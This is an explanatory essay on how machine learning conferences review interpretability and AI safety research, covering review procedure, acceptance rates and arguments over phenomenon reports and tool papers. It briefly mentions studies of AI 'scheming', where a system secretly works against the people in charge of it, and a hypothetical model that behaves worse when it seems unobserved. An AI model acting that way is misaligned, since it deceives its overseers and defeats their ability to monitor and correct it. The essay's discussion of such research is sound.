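# How machine learning conferences review interpretability and AI safety research

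## How a conference decides, and which papers are in dispute

Most machine learning research earns formal recognition through a few annual conferences. The three most prestigious are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit finished papers, other researchers review them without knowing who wrote them, and the organisers accept roughly a quarter to a third. An accepted paper is a full publication, like a journal article in other sciences.

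Some researchers who work on interpretability (how a trained model arrives at its outputs) and on AI safety (preventing harm from advanced AI) think machine learning conferences undervalue some of their work. They complain mainly about how conferences treat papers that report odd model behavior and papers that supply tools for studying models. Other researchers reply that reviewers are right to reject weak work, or that the rejections are mostly bad luck. These claims are hard to judge without knowing how a paper gets accepted.

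### Why conferences matter so much

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, point out that the most prestigious venues in computer science are often conferences rather than journals. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar review ratings, demographics and job histories. They estimate that an acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two, with the largest effect for students and postdocs. Even 3 points is a large effect for one decision, given that about 11% of the PhD graduates in their wider data were joining such a firm by 2020. The estimate assumes that the matched authors' careers would otherwise have run in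 parallel, which nobody can check directly.

When the chairs of ICLR 2027 explained the conference's new limits on submissions, they began with why it reviews papers at all. They wrote that the main purpose is to pick out the findings that deserve broad attention, since no one can read everything. They said review should also push authors to make their work more solid, and help institutions hand out jobs, grants and computing time. It also gives research credibility with people who can't assess it themselves but have to make policy or business decisions based on it. That last purpose matters a good deal for safety research, which often has officials among its intended readers.

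An undated guide on a University of Notre Dame site, *Mentoring Conferences Journals*, ranks the top conferences equal to good journals but below the best ones. Still, journal authors evidently want the conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) is giving poster space this December to 88 papers that journals have already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and gives "increased visibility" as a reason.

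### One paper, from submission to decision

Submissions to ICLR 2026 were due on 24 September 2025 and had to be anonymous, with a main text of at most nine pages. The program chairs, who run the whole process, can reject a paper without a full review, which is called a desk rejection. ICLR's author guide lists grounds such as revealing an author's identity or exceeding the page limit, and in 2026 the chairs also desk-rejected papers that cited works that do not exist.

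Reviewers then bid on papers based on the abstracts, and software assigns three reviewers to each paper. Each paper also gets an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, the area chair can replace up to two of the three reviewers and must add a fourth by hand. These assignments may be decisive for work in a small subfield, because four reviewers who know the interpretability literature will probably read an interpretability paper differently from four who don't.

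The reviewers then have about three weeks. ICLR asks them to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. Each reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection and gives an overall reviewer score. People usually compare papers by their mean score. The scale varies by conference. The NeurIPS 2026 scale runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and reviewers also give separate marks for quality, clarity, significance, originality and their own confidence. An area chair can ask for improvements to a poor review, or bring in an emergency reviewer if a review never arrives.

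On 11 November the authors see the reviews, and they have about three weeks to respond. At ICLR they can also upload a revised paper with new results, and reviewers can change their scores in response. NeurIPS lets authors describe new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters per review, but they cannot revise the paper. ICML allows three rounds (authors, reviewer, authors again) of 5,000 characters each.

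In 2026 NeurIPS also asked area chairs to start earlier on the meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and explains the area chair's recommendation. The meta-review normally comes at the end, but NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* asks for a first version before authors reply, naming the objections that would decide the outcome. An area chair can therefore tell authors early on to ignore a reviewer's demand for an irrelevant experiment. The change should help an unusual paper if the area chair understands it and hurt it otherwise.

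The authors have one more power at this stage, which is to leave. Many look at their scores and withdraw.

If a paper stays under review, the reviewers and the area chair continue discussing it in private. At ICLR, the area chair may call a video meeting about a borderline paper, and reviewers can still change their scores. The area chair then writes the meta-review and recommends a decision. The scores inform this recommendation but don't determine it. NeurIPS allows an area chair to overrule even unanimous reviewers, but it expects a justification as thorough as a full review and tells reviewers that this is rare.

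Two more layers can still change the result. A senior area chair, who oversees a group of area chairs, compares their recommendations and questions the ones that look too harsh or too lenient. The program chairs then go through the borderline papers with the senior area chairs, along with the papers where an area chair wants to go against the reviewers. Authors hear on 22 January. (That was the plan, at least; in 2026 a leak of authors' and reviewers' identities disrupted the discussion stage.)

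Many people can formally change the outcome, but in practice the area chair probably has the most influence. ICLR (2026) had 1,634 area chairs and 79 senior area chairs, or about 8 decided papers for each area chair and 174 for each senior area chair, which is too many to read closely in a few weeks. NeurIPS told its area chairs that their judgement about how to weigh the reviews "largely determines our program".

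### What outsiders can see

ICLR and NeurIPS both review papers on a website called OpenReview, but they make very different amounts of the process public. ICLR posts the reviews of every paper during the discussion, without the reviewers' names, and anyone who logs in can comment under their own name. Afterwards it adds the authors' names to every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and keeps the papers and reviews online. A rejected paper can still be submitted elsewhere. ICLR has kept these rules for 2027.

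NeurIPS publishes reviews and meta-reviews for accepted papers. A rejected paper stays hidden unless its authors opt in to making it public within two weeks. So anyone who wants to study rejected papers in bulk, as Miserocchi and colleagues did, more or less has to use ICLR. The authors who opt in at NeurIPS may well be the ones who felt most wronged.

### Two acceptance rates from one conference

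ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions, 76,139 reviews and 18,054 reviewers, according to the conference's retrospective. That is a little over four reviews per reviewer and a little under four per submission. The chairs desk-rejected 779 papers and authors withdrew 5,042. Of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, 5,355 were accepted and 8,408 were rejected.

ICLR reports this as an acceptance rate of 27.4%. The rate is a share of all submissions, but it is easy to mistake for a share of decisions because it directly follows the counts of accepted and rejected papers. Acceptances make up a much higher share of decisions.

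| What goes in the denominator | Papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions, including desk-rejected and withdrawn papers | 19,525 | 27.4% |
| All submissions except desk-rejected papers | 18,746 | 28.6% |
| Only papers that received a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% |

(The desk-rejected, withdrawn and decided papers add up to 59 more than the stated total. The discrepancy is too small to affect any of these rates much.)

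The 27.4% and 38.9% acceptance rates are both correct, but the first counts withdrawn papers and the second leaves them out. The lower rate is more useful to a team estimating its chances at submission, while the higher one is better for studying how area chairs decide, because no area chair ruled on a withdrawn paper. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, a tally drawn from OpenReview, puts the mean score of withdrawn papers at 3.36, against 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones. Most people who withdrew presumably expected a rejection, so leaving their papers out makes the conference look less selective than it was.

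This could badly mislead anyone comparing research areas. Imagine two areas with 100 submissions and 27 acceptances each, and no desk rejections. In the first, 10 papers are withdrawn; in the second, 40. Both areas accept 27% of submissions, but the acceptance rate as a share of decisions is 30% in the first and 45% in the second.

Comparisons between conferences require the same care. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. The comparable figure for ICLR is 27.4%.

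### The papers in dispute

Interpretability and safety are subject areas. A typical interpretability project would trace which parts of a language model produce the word "Paris" when the model completes a sentence about the capital of France. This kind of work, which studies a model's internal computations, is called mechanistic interpretability. Safety research includes alignment, which tries to make models pursue what people intend, and more everyday protections. For example, *VLMGuard*, one of the journal papers at this year's NeurIPS, is about detecting malicious prompts sent to models that take both images and text.

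The dispute is at least as much about the kind of contribution a paper makes as about its subject area. The usual paper proposes a method and shows that it beats earlier ones. One example is *The Polar Express*, which received an honourable mention at ICLR 2026. Noah Amsel and colleagues give a new way to compute a matrix operation used in a popular training algorithm. They prove that their method minimises worst-case error and show that it trains a GPT-2 model better than recent alternatives do. A reviewer knows to check the proof, check that the competing methods were tested fairly, and compare the results.

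A phenomenon report is a paper whose main contribution is to show that a model or training process does something unexpected, with or without an explanation. One example is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and colleagues. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that leading language models did on average 39% worse across six tasks when the request was spread over several turns than when a single message contained all of it. Most of the drop came from models becoming less reliable, and only a little from reduced ability. The models tended to guess early at what the user wanted and then stick with the guess. Since there is no competing method to compare it with, a reviewer has to ask whether the effect is real, whether people already knew about it, and whether it matters.

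That paper won one of ICLR's Outstanding Paper awards, so conference reviewers can recognise a good phenomenon report. But one prize is little evidence of how other such reports fare, especially since this paper had a very large experiment and a result that any chatbot user can appreciate.

A tool paper contributes software, a dataset, a benchmark or a measuring method for others to use. In interpretability, this could be a code library that lets researchers record and alter the signals inside a model as it runs. Reviewers have difficulty judging a tool's value because it depends on whether people take it up, and at submission hardly anyone has had the chance. The paper may also contain no new ideas, only a lot of careful engineering. Some tool papers can instead be submitted to NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets, which has its own reviewing guidelines.

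These categories can overlap. A safety paper that proposes a method and beats a benchmark looks like any other submission, and a report of a phenomenon can have nothing to do with safety. The complaint is strongest for papers that fit both by subject and by kind of contribution, such as a report of a worrying model behaviour or a library for looking inside networks.

The official rules don't exclude interpretability or safety papers. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists the interpretation of learned representations, safety, benchmarks and software libraries among its topics, and ICLR tells reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics and doesn't name interpretability or safety, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The call also invites close analysis of how existing methods behave,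 and authors can now label their paper with a contribution type.

Any problem must lie in how people apply the rules, and the organisers partly concede that there is one. NeurIPS tells its area chairs, "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". The ICLR 2027 chairs divide a reviewer's judgement into correctness, which they consider mostly objective, and significance, which they call "entirely subjective" and a matter of a community's shared taste. A small field whose taste differs from the majority's could therefore do badly even if no reviewer made a factual mistake.

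The question is whether reviewers and chairs judge phenomenon reports and tool papers in interpretability and safety by criteria that miss their value. A rejection alone can't answer this, because a paper can be rejected for its flaws, an unlucky draw of reviewers or a misapplied standard. If luck is to blame, a second set of reviewers would often have accepted the paper. If the paper was weak, the reviews should point to errors or missing evidence that a later reading confirms. If the criteria are the problem, reviewers should keep rejecting sound papers of these kinds while accepting method papers that are no better, and should ask for a new technique or a benchmark win that the rejected papers never needed.

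## The case that conferences undervalue this work

The complaint is scattered across position papers, blog posts and forum comments, and few of the people who make it hold every part of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Alignment research needs reports of surprising model behaviour, and tools for studying models.
2. Conference reviewers reward new methods and better benchmark scores.
3. Few of those reviewers know the alignment literature.
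4. Review is slow.
5. So conferences reject valuable work, or authors distort it to fit, or they never submit it.

Most of the support is testimony from researchers, who describe their own reviews or what they take to be common knowledge. Alignment researchers mostly give conceptual and mathematical papers as their examples, while the people who complain about how reviewers treat observations and tools mostly work elsewhere in machine learning, or in psychology. The argument depends on both groups describing the same problem, which is plausible but needs checking.

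### 1. Alignment research needs observations and tools

Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, make the general case for this kind of work. They distinguish research that tries to build better learning systems from research that tries to understand learning systems. They argue that theory alone can't provide this understanding, because real systems are too complex for current mathematics. Theorists also can't state many of the theorems they want, because nobody has formally defined a "natural" image or text. Experimenters can work without such a definition, much as biologists study life without defining it.

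Nakkiran and Belkin therefore think a well-designed surprising experiment deserves publication "with or without a candidate explanation". They would also publish new measuring tools, which they compare to the microscope. Their example is feature visualization, a 2017 interpretability technique for inspecting the inside of a neural network.

They count an experiment as surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than 99%, would have predicted the result wrongly. Because a single reviewer can't poll the field, they ask reviewers to be generous. In their view, publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm compared with suppressing a surprising one. That view is easier to accept for one paper than for a conference with almost 20,000 submissions, where every unsurprising experiment uses up reviewers' time.

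Nakkiran and Belkin don't discuss alignment, but their argument extends easily to it. Someone who wants to stop a model from deceiving its users needs a way to detect when it does so. The founders of the new Alignment Journal similarly ask, in *An alignment journal features and policies*, for research that emphasises scientific and conceptual understanding over capability gains on benchmarks. But they plan to start with mostly conceptual and theoretical work, so their view only partly supports phenomenon reports and tool papers.

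This is probably the least controversial of the five premises. Someone could test it by tracing the origins of the safety techniques that developers now use. If few of them depended on an earlier paper that reported a phenomenon or introduced a tool, alignment research needs such papers less than these writers believe.

### 2. Reviewers reward new methods and benchmark gains

According to Nakkiran and Belkin, reviewers often judge a scientific paper by how much it improves performance in practice, and ask purely experimental papers for a theoretical justification. They call this "folklore" but list some reasons to believe it. When they wrote, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for experimental science without theorems, and no guidelines for reviewing it. Those gaps have since narrowed. It is harder to tell whether reviewers have changed, but *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical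 Research in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the complaint as still true.

In *Throwback Thursday*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel suggests how conferences could undervalue papers that report observations even if no reviewer is biased against them. Volunteer reviewers with too many papers read each one quickly and fall back on crude questions, such as whether the paper reaches the state of the art or whether the algorithm seems fancy. A paper that reports a phenomenon has no algorithm and no score to beat, so it fails both tests however good it is.

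The most concrete testimony comes from Jeff Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol whose group tests claims that neural networks resemble human minds. In an undated blog post, apparently from 2022, he says editors don't dispute his group's findings but reject its papers for not solving the problems they identify. One ICML reviewer thanked the group for its extra experiments but kept the same recommendation because the paper offered no way to overcome the problem. An ICLR reviewer said the paper would have been stronger with "mechanisms or solutions" for the bias it described, and a NeurIPS reviewer complained that the group had not suggested a model closer to human behaviour.

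Bowers thinks these reviewers misunderstand falsification. Suppose researchers build a network that passes some test and conclude that networks of this kind see objects as people do. If Bowers then shows that the network fails in ways people don't, the conclusion loses its support. Reviewers tend to reply that some other network might succeed. Bowers agrees, but says that nobody should have to refute every possible model to refute a conclusion about existing ones. He accepts that many failures aren't worth publishing, because the original claim has to be important and the new evidence has to undermine it.

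Bowers's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. The ICML editor said that a fix "is not necessary for acceptance", and objected that the paper largely reproduced known failures and needed a more thorough investigation. If accurate, that is a reasonable ground for rejection. Bowers also chose the excerpts himself, and they are about papers he wanted to publish. One example comes from a journal, *PLOS Computational Biology*, which suggests that the preference for solutions isn't limited to machine learning conferences.

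The contribution types that NeurIPS (2026) introduced this year are partly an answer to this sort of complaint. Main-track authors choose between General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for every type but are supposed to interpret the criteria differently for each. None of the types is meant for surprising observations or for tools, and the organisers warn that negative results face a high bar for significance and originality. But they give *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an empirical study of training pruned networks, as an example of a General paper. They evidently think that experimental investigation belongs in that category, though their examples don't show whether reviewers agree.

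The premise that conferences favor papers with new methods would be false if equally sound papers without one were accepted as often. It would also look weak if reviewers of rejected papers that report a phenomenon mostly asked for missing controls and rarely for a new method. Anyone can check the second point in ICLR's public reviews.

### 3. Few reviewers know the alignment literature

In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, Seb Farquhar listed the main reasons he saw for alignment researchers not submitting to peer-reviewed venues. He wrote that these venues have few expert reviewers in alignment, so the reviews are poor and "complain about things which are distractions", and that reviewers often put in little effort. This is one researcher's impression, and he gave no examples.

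The Alignment Journal's founders describe the conferences' reviewer pool as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated", but they grant that conferences publish some strong safety work. They criticize traditional journals, rather than conferences, for unfamiliarity with the alignment literature. Adam Shimi, who proposed an alignment journal in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), expected NeurIPS reviews to be useful but doubted they would focus on what alignment researchers care about. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

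Ryan Carey replied that several conferences had created keywords for safety, and that authors could now expect reviewers who were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. About ten safety papers had appeared at such venues in the previous year, and Carey expected their authors to become reviewers under the same keywords. If this continued, the shortage of informed reviewers should be much smaller five years later.

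Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a more favorable account of academic review in the LessWrong thread *Review AI alignment posts*, where Farquhar's comment also appeared. Shah said that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on a paper's details, and that researchers commonly consider a review bad if it only says "not novel". He worried more about the forum's own commenters, who didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details. Shah's account is also testimony, but it is useful because he was not defending the conferences against a complaint about his own papers.

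The organisers could fairly easily check whether most reviewers of alignment papers have written alignment papers themselves, since they know who reviewed each paper and what those people have published. If most have, the premise that these papers mostly go to reviewers from outside the field would be false. Outsiders can't run this check because the reviewers are anonymous.

### 4. Review is slow

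Farquhar wrote that peer-reviewed venues consider a turnaround of about four months good. Recent review cycles at NeurIPS and ICLR took about that long. NeurIPS took full papers until 6 May 2026 and sent decisions on 24 September, 141 days later. ICLR's last cycle took 120 days. A paper rejected by NeurIPS and then accepted by ICLR would spend about 260 days in review, plus any wait between the two.

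But authors usually post a preprint long before the decision, so other researchers can read the work right away. The delay hurts people who wait for a conference's approval, such as employers, funders and officials. A commenter on Shimi's proposal liked the existing combination of preprints and conferences for its speed, because journal papers are often a year or more out of date when they appear. If other researchers cite and build on safety preprints at about the same rate before and after acceptance, the delay probably does little damage to the research itself.

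### 5. Conferences lose valuable work, or change it

The work that alignment researchers cite as prone to rejection is mostly conceptual. Shimi called two papers "hard sells" to conferences: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about trained models that might pursue goals of their own, and *Logical Induction*, which presents a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. Carey agreed that work like this was very hard to publish. The Alignment Journal's founders say more generally that some careful research doesn't suit conferences, for instance because it doesn't raise a capability score on a widely accepted benchmark.

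Carey shared this complaint, but guessed in 2021 that only about two great papers a year couldn't get into top AI venues. He said he would want to see more than 20 before starting a journal. The field has grown a lot since he made that guess.

The second kind of harm is pressure to change the work, which can affect even papers that aren't rejected. Carey mentioned "some pressure to write research that's more 'normie'", meaning more conventional, though he thought this was acceptable in return for being in a prestigious field. For example, a team might find that a model behaves worse when it seems to treat a situation as unobserved. Expecting a reviewer to ask for a solution, as Bowers's reviewers did, the team might add a quick training fix and a table in which the fix beats two older methods.

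Adding a fix may get a paper about an observed behaviour accepted, but it can also distort the paper. Space in the main text is tight, so the team may move the experiments that would show how widely the behaviour occurs to an appendix, or never run them. Reviewers may now judge the work as a method paper, and a hasty fix makes for a weak method paper. Later readers may remember the fix and overlook the observation. None of this is visible in acceptance statistics, where the distorted paper counts as a success.

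The mechanism is believable, but neither Carey nor Bowers gives an example of a paper that changed in this way. Someone could look for examples by comparing early preprints of phenomenon reports with the accepted versions. Review was improving the papers if authors mostly added controls and replications, but the critics would have a strong argument if the additions were mostly methods and benchmark tables that later work ignored.

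Unsubmitted work is the hardest to count. Farquhar lists reasons that alignment researchers don't submit to conferences, but one of them weakens the case that conferences undervalue the work. He says that many of these researchers have never learned to write a paper that a machine learning conference would accept, and that bad early experiences put them off. A good mentor might help them more than different reviewing criteria would. A survey could ask researchers who released alignment preprints or forum posts in a given year whether they submitted the work and, if not, why. If most had submitted, or had held back for reasons unrelated to how they expected reviewers to treat them, it would be wrong to say that fear of unfair review keeps this work out of conferences.

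### A separate track for refutations

Some critics want conferences to have a separate track for papers showing that earlier papers were wrong. Like phenomenon reports, such papers often contain no new method and are valuable for their findings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make this proposal in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*.

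Schaeffer and colleagues begin by noting that conferences sometimes accept flawed work and even give it prizes. One of ICML's Outstanding Papers in 2022 proposed condensing training data to protect privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. Conferences have no editorial board that can retract such a paper and no standard way to attach a correction. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing would keep flawed papers out, because reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and are too few for the number of submissions.

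So criticism ends up on blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks it and a large following can matter more than being right. In one of their examples, a researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned alternative. The researcher said publicly that the community wouldn't value a paper about this, and wrote it up only on Twitter. If that account is right, it is a clear example of useful work that nobody submitted.

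Critics can already submit to the main track, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticised, and so don't care about the criticism either. Occasionally a reviewer has ties to the criticised authors. Refutations also need checks that other papers don't, such as whether those authors had a fair chance to respond. The new track would be for rigorous, constructive criticism of a paper's central claims, and criticism of influential papers would carry more weight.

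The best precedent for this argument is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. The organisers said at the time that NeurIPS gave people too little incentive to work on data and benchmarks, and that the main track's criteria might not suit such papers. This admission by the organisers themselves is particularly relevant to tool papers.

The main track already accepts some refutations, which is an obvious weakness in the case for the proposal. A 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues won an award, and it found that many deep reinforcement learning algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that papers like this have a harder time in review. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. They also admit that refutations can be wrong, and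 cite one whose authors later found errors in their own experiments. To guard against this, they would invite the criticised authors to take part in the review.

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in its position paper track, and this December it is trying a related idea, a track for reproducibility studies. In *MLRC 2026*, the announcement of the new track, the organisers concede that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward such studies, and say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

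The new track is more limited than the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper must have reproducibility as its central focus and must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately left "reproducibility" out of their track's name because an experiment can reproduce perfectly even when its authors drew the wrong conclusion from it. The NeurIPS track would allow some criticism of such conclusions, since it accepts studies that test a claim in new settings. A critic who accepts every number in an interpretability paper and disputes only their interpretation would probably still have to submit to the main track.

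## The case that conference standards serve the field

People defend conference standards for different reasons. Some say that preparing for review improves safety research. Others say that safety is now an ordinary conference subject, so complaints about its treatment are out of date. Still others say that good papers in every field get rejected by bad luck, and that safety researchers mistake this for prejudice. An author who expects a critical reader may do better work even if the verdict is partly random, though it is awkward to praise review as a filter while calling its decisions random.

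### Review as discipline

David Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recounts conversations with AI safety researchers outside universities who didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They told Krueger, an AI professor, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger replied that they were overlooking people they didn't know who had useful expertise, and concluded that funders should insist on work that outsiders can follow. He also pointed out that researchers have an incentive not to publish, because it keeps more skilled people from criticizing their work.

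One commenter, who writes for both forums and reviewed venues, said researchers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would have "quickly demolished" their work as a duplicate of something they hadn't read. Another had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers, some of whom couldn't understand the posts well enough to say whether they were wrong. Such unclear writing would be a serious failing in a report of a phenomenon, which is useful only if other people can check that the phenomenon exists.

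The main objection in the discussion was that publishing at conferences takes too much time. One alignment researcher thought that, for some people, it would at least halve the time left for working out ideas and explaining them to colleagues, and could also push them towards different topics. A supporter of Krueger replied that this objection overlooks readers, who get most of the benefit of publishing. Neither backed up their claim with figures. A third commenter agreed with Krueger but called conference reviewing "atrocious" and suggested posting a properly written preprint instead. If a preprint brings most of the benefit, Krueger has made a good case for academic writing but a weaker one for conferences.

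Outside criticism may matter most when the claim is alarming. Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it, may repeat the errors scientists made fifty years ago when they claimed to have taught apes language. They say that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the scheming papers, and that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into odd behaviour. A reviewer from outside the group could partly correct for this, but might also know none of the alignment literature and ask for an irrelevant fix.

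### Two communities studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, describes what can happen when researchers work apart from the existing literature. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying the internals of language models in 2016. They started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL, a leading NLP conference, opened an interpretability track in 2020.

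Mechanistic interpretability began separately. Chris Olah coined the term for work on image models, to distinguish it from the dominant technique of the time, which highlighted the pixels behind a model's answer. Researchers who took up Olah's approach later moved to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe say these researchers' goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing, but their culture was different. Many had come to the subject because they feared that AI threatened human existence, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

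One result was duplicated work. An example is activation patching, which means copying internal signals from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

NLP researchers had also run into problems with probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal signals. Early studies often lacked a good baseline, a simpler method to compare against. Many probes seemed to extract more information from random signals than from those of a trained model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer mechanistic methods have many of the same weaknesses.

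Saphra and Wiegreffe are closer to the older community, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts. But the dates of earlier papers are easy to check and support the charge of duplication. The timing is a bigger problem for defenders of conferences, because the friction became visible after mechanistic researchers had started publishing at conferences. These researchers mostly chose general machine learning venues over NLP ones, and reviewers there evidently let some omissions through.

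Those reviewers may not have known the missing literature either. Saphra had found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. This supports the complaint that conferences have too few informed reviewers, but here the shortage probably made the reviews too lenient.

The two communities have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, has co-authors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities. It divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the explanation.

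### A result that better baselines undid

A good example of such testing involves sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature matches a concept a person would recognise. If so, a probe built on these features should work better than an ordinary probe when training data is scarce or mislabelled. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and collaborators including Nanda posted encouraging results on LessWrong, then spent a few months expanding them into a paper.

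In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, including one for telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new test data. They then added sparse autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options and checked whether the test scores improved.

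With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked sparse autoencoder probes on 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without them. Adding these probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. Validation data is unreliable for choosing a method when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data. For those conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and found that logistic regression did better on average.

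Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, admit that promising results "initially tricked" them. When they let the sparse autoencoder probes use a whole text instead of only its last token (a word or piece of a word), the probes' win rate against the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also use the whole text, and the win rate fell to 8.7%.

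The researchers found this problem themselves while turning a forum post into a full paper, and they credit no referee or commenter. Defenders of conferences can reasonably say that writing a full paper encouraged the extra checks, though conscientious researchers might have run them anyway.

Forum readers did help interpret the result afterwards. One argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse than the standard probes in this comparison, and that using the same layer of the model for every task favoured the probes. Someone who replied accepted the point about layers in principle but doubted that it made much difference. The result also leaves open whether sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

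In 2025, ICML published a paper by Kantamneni and colleagues that reported a negative result about a popular tool and offered no replacement. The paper is a counterexample to the claim that reviewers always want a solution.

Critics of conferences also have a counterexample, in which reviewers missed a problem that forum writers caught. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that a language model arranges concepts in a simple way. In their account, concepts related by hierarchy, such as "mammal" and "dog", lie at right angles in a sense the paper defines, and categories form regular geometric shapes. The work won a best paper award at an ICML workshop, and ICLR then selected the full paper for a talk in 2025, which most accepted papers don't get.

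A LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported the same structure in places where it shouldn't exist. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reported similar results from random data. The forum version shows the shapes appearing even when random numbers replace the model's learned word representations. In the model's 2,048-dimensional internal space, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. The critique removes much of the evidence for the structure, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks it. NLP researchers had learned years earlier, from problems with probes, to compare their results with random signals.

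To its credit, ICLR gave the critics a place to present their work at the same 2025 meeting. Conferences also assign every paper a few reviewers, while forums can't be relied on to catch such problems. The Alignment Journal's founders say that informal feedback is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

### Safety as an ordinary subject

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In the same article, Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Conferences are also publishing more safety papers.

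Conferences now also accept quite specialised interpretability work. ICML 2026 accepted Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which audits the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders and would interest few people outside the subfield. Chanin's checks included whether a test gives the same score when rerun on the same autoencoder, and whether its scores match the known answers on artificial examples. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests.

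Much of the testimony against conferences also dates from around 2021 and 2022. If safety authors have become reviewers since then, as Carey expected, some of that testimony describes a reviewer pool that has changed.

People who think conferences undervalue this work can reply that some kinds of paper may be unpopular even when their subject is popular. Even if conferences accept hundreds of papers on new defences against malicious prompts, that is little evidence of how reviewers treat a report of strange behaviour. The rise in MATS applications shows that more people want to do safety research, but it doesn't measure how much reviewers value that research.

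Some of the complaints are also recent. Schaeffer and colleagues made theirs in 2025. The Alignment Journal's founders wrote in 2026 that existing venues serve part of the field but leave "significant gaps", though they have an interest in promoting their own journal. The field's growth could even make reviews worse for a while, if submissions increase faster than the number of experienced reviewers.

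### Bad luck in every field

ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026, so most papers in every area were rejected. Reviewers often disagree, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees frequently reached different decisions. On this view, a safety paper's rejection needs no explanation specific to safety research.

Bad luck could easily look like bias. Suppose every paper has a 27.4% chance of acceptance, whatever its subject or quality, and a research group submits five papers. The chance that all five are rejected is 0.726^5, or about 20%. Among 100 such groups, about 20 would have every paper rejected by chance alone, and those groups are the most likely to write a blog post about their rejections.

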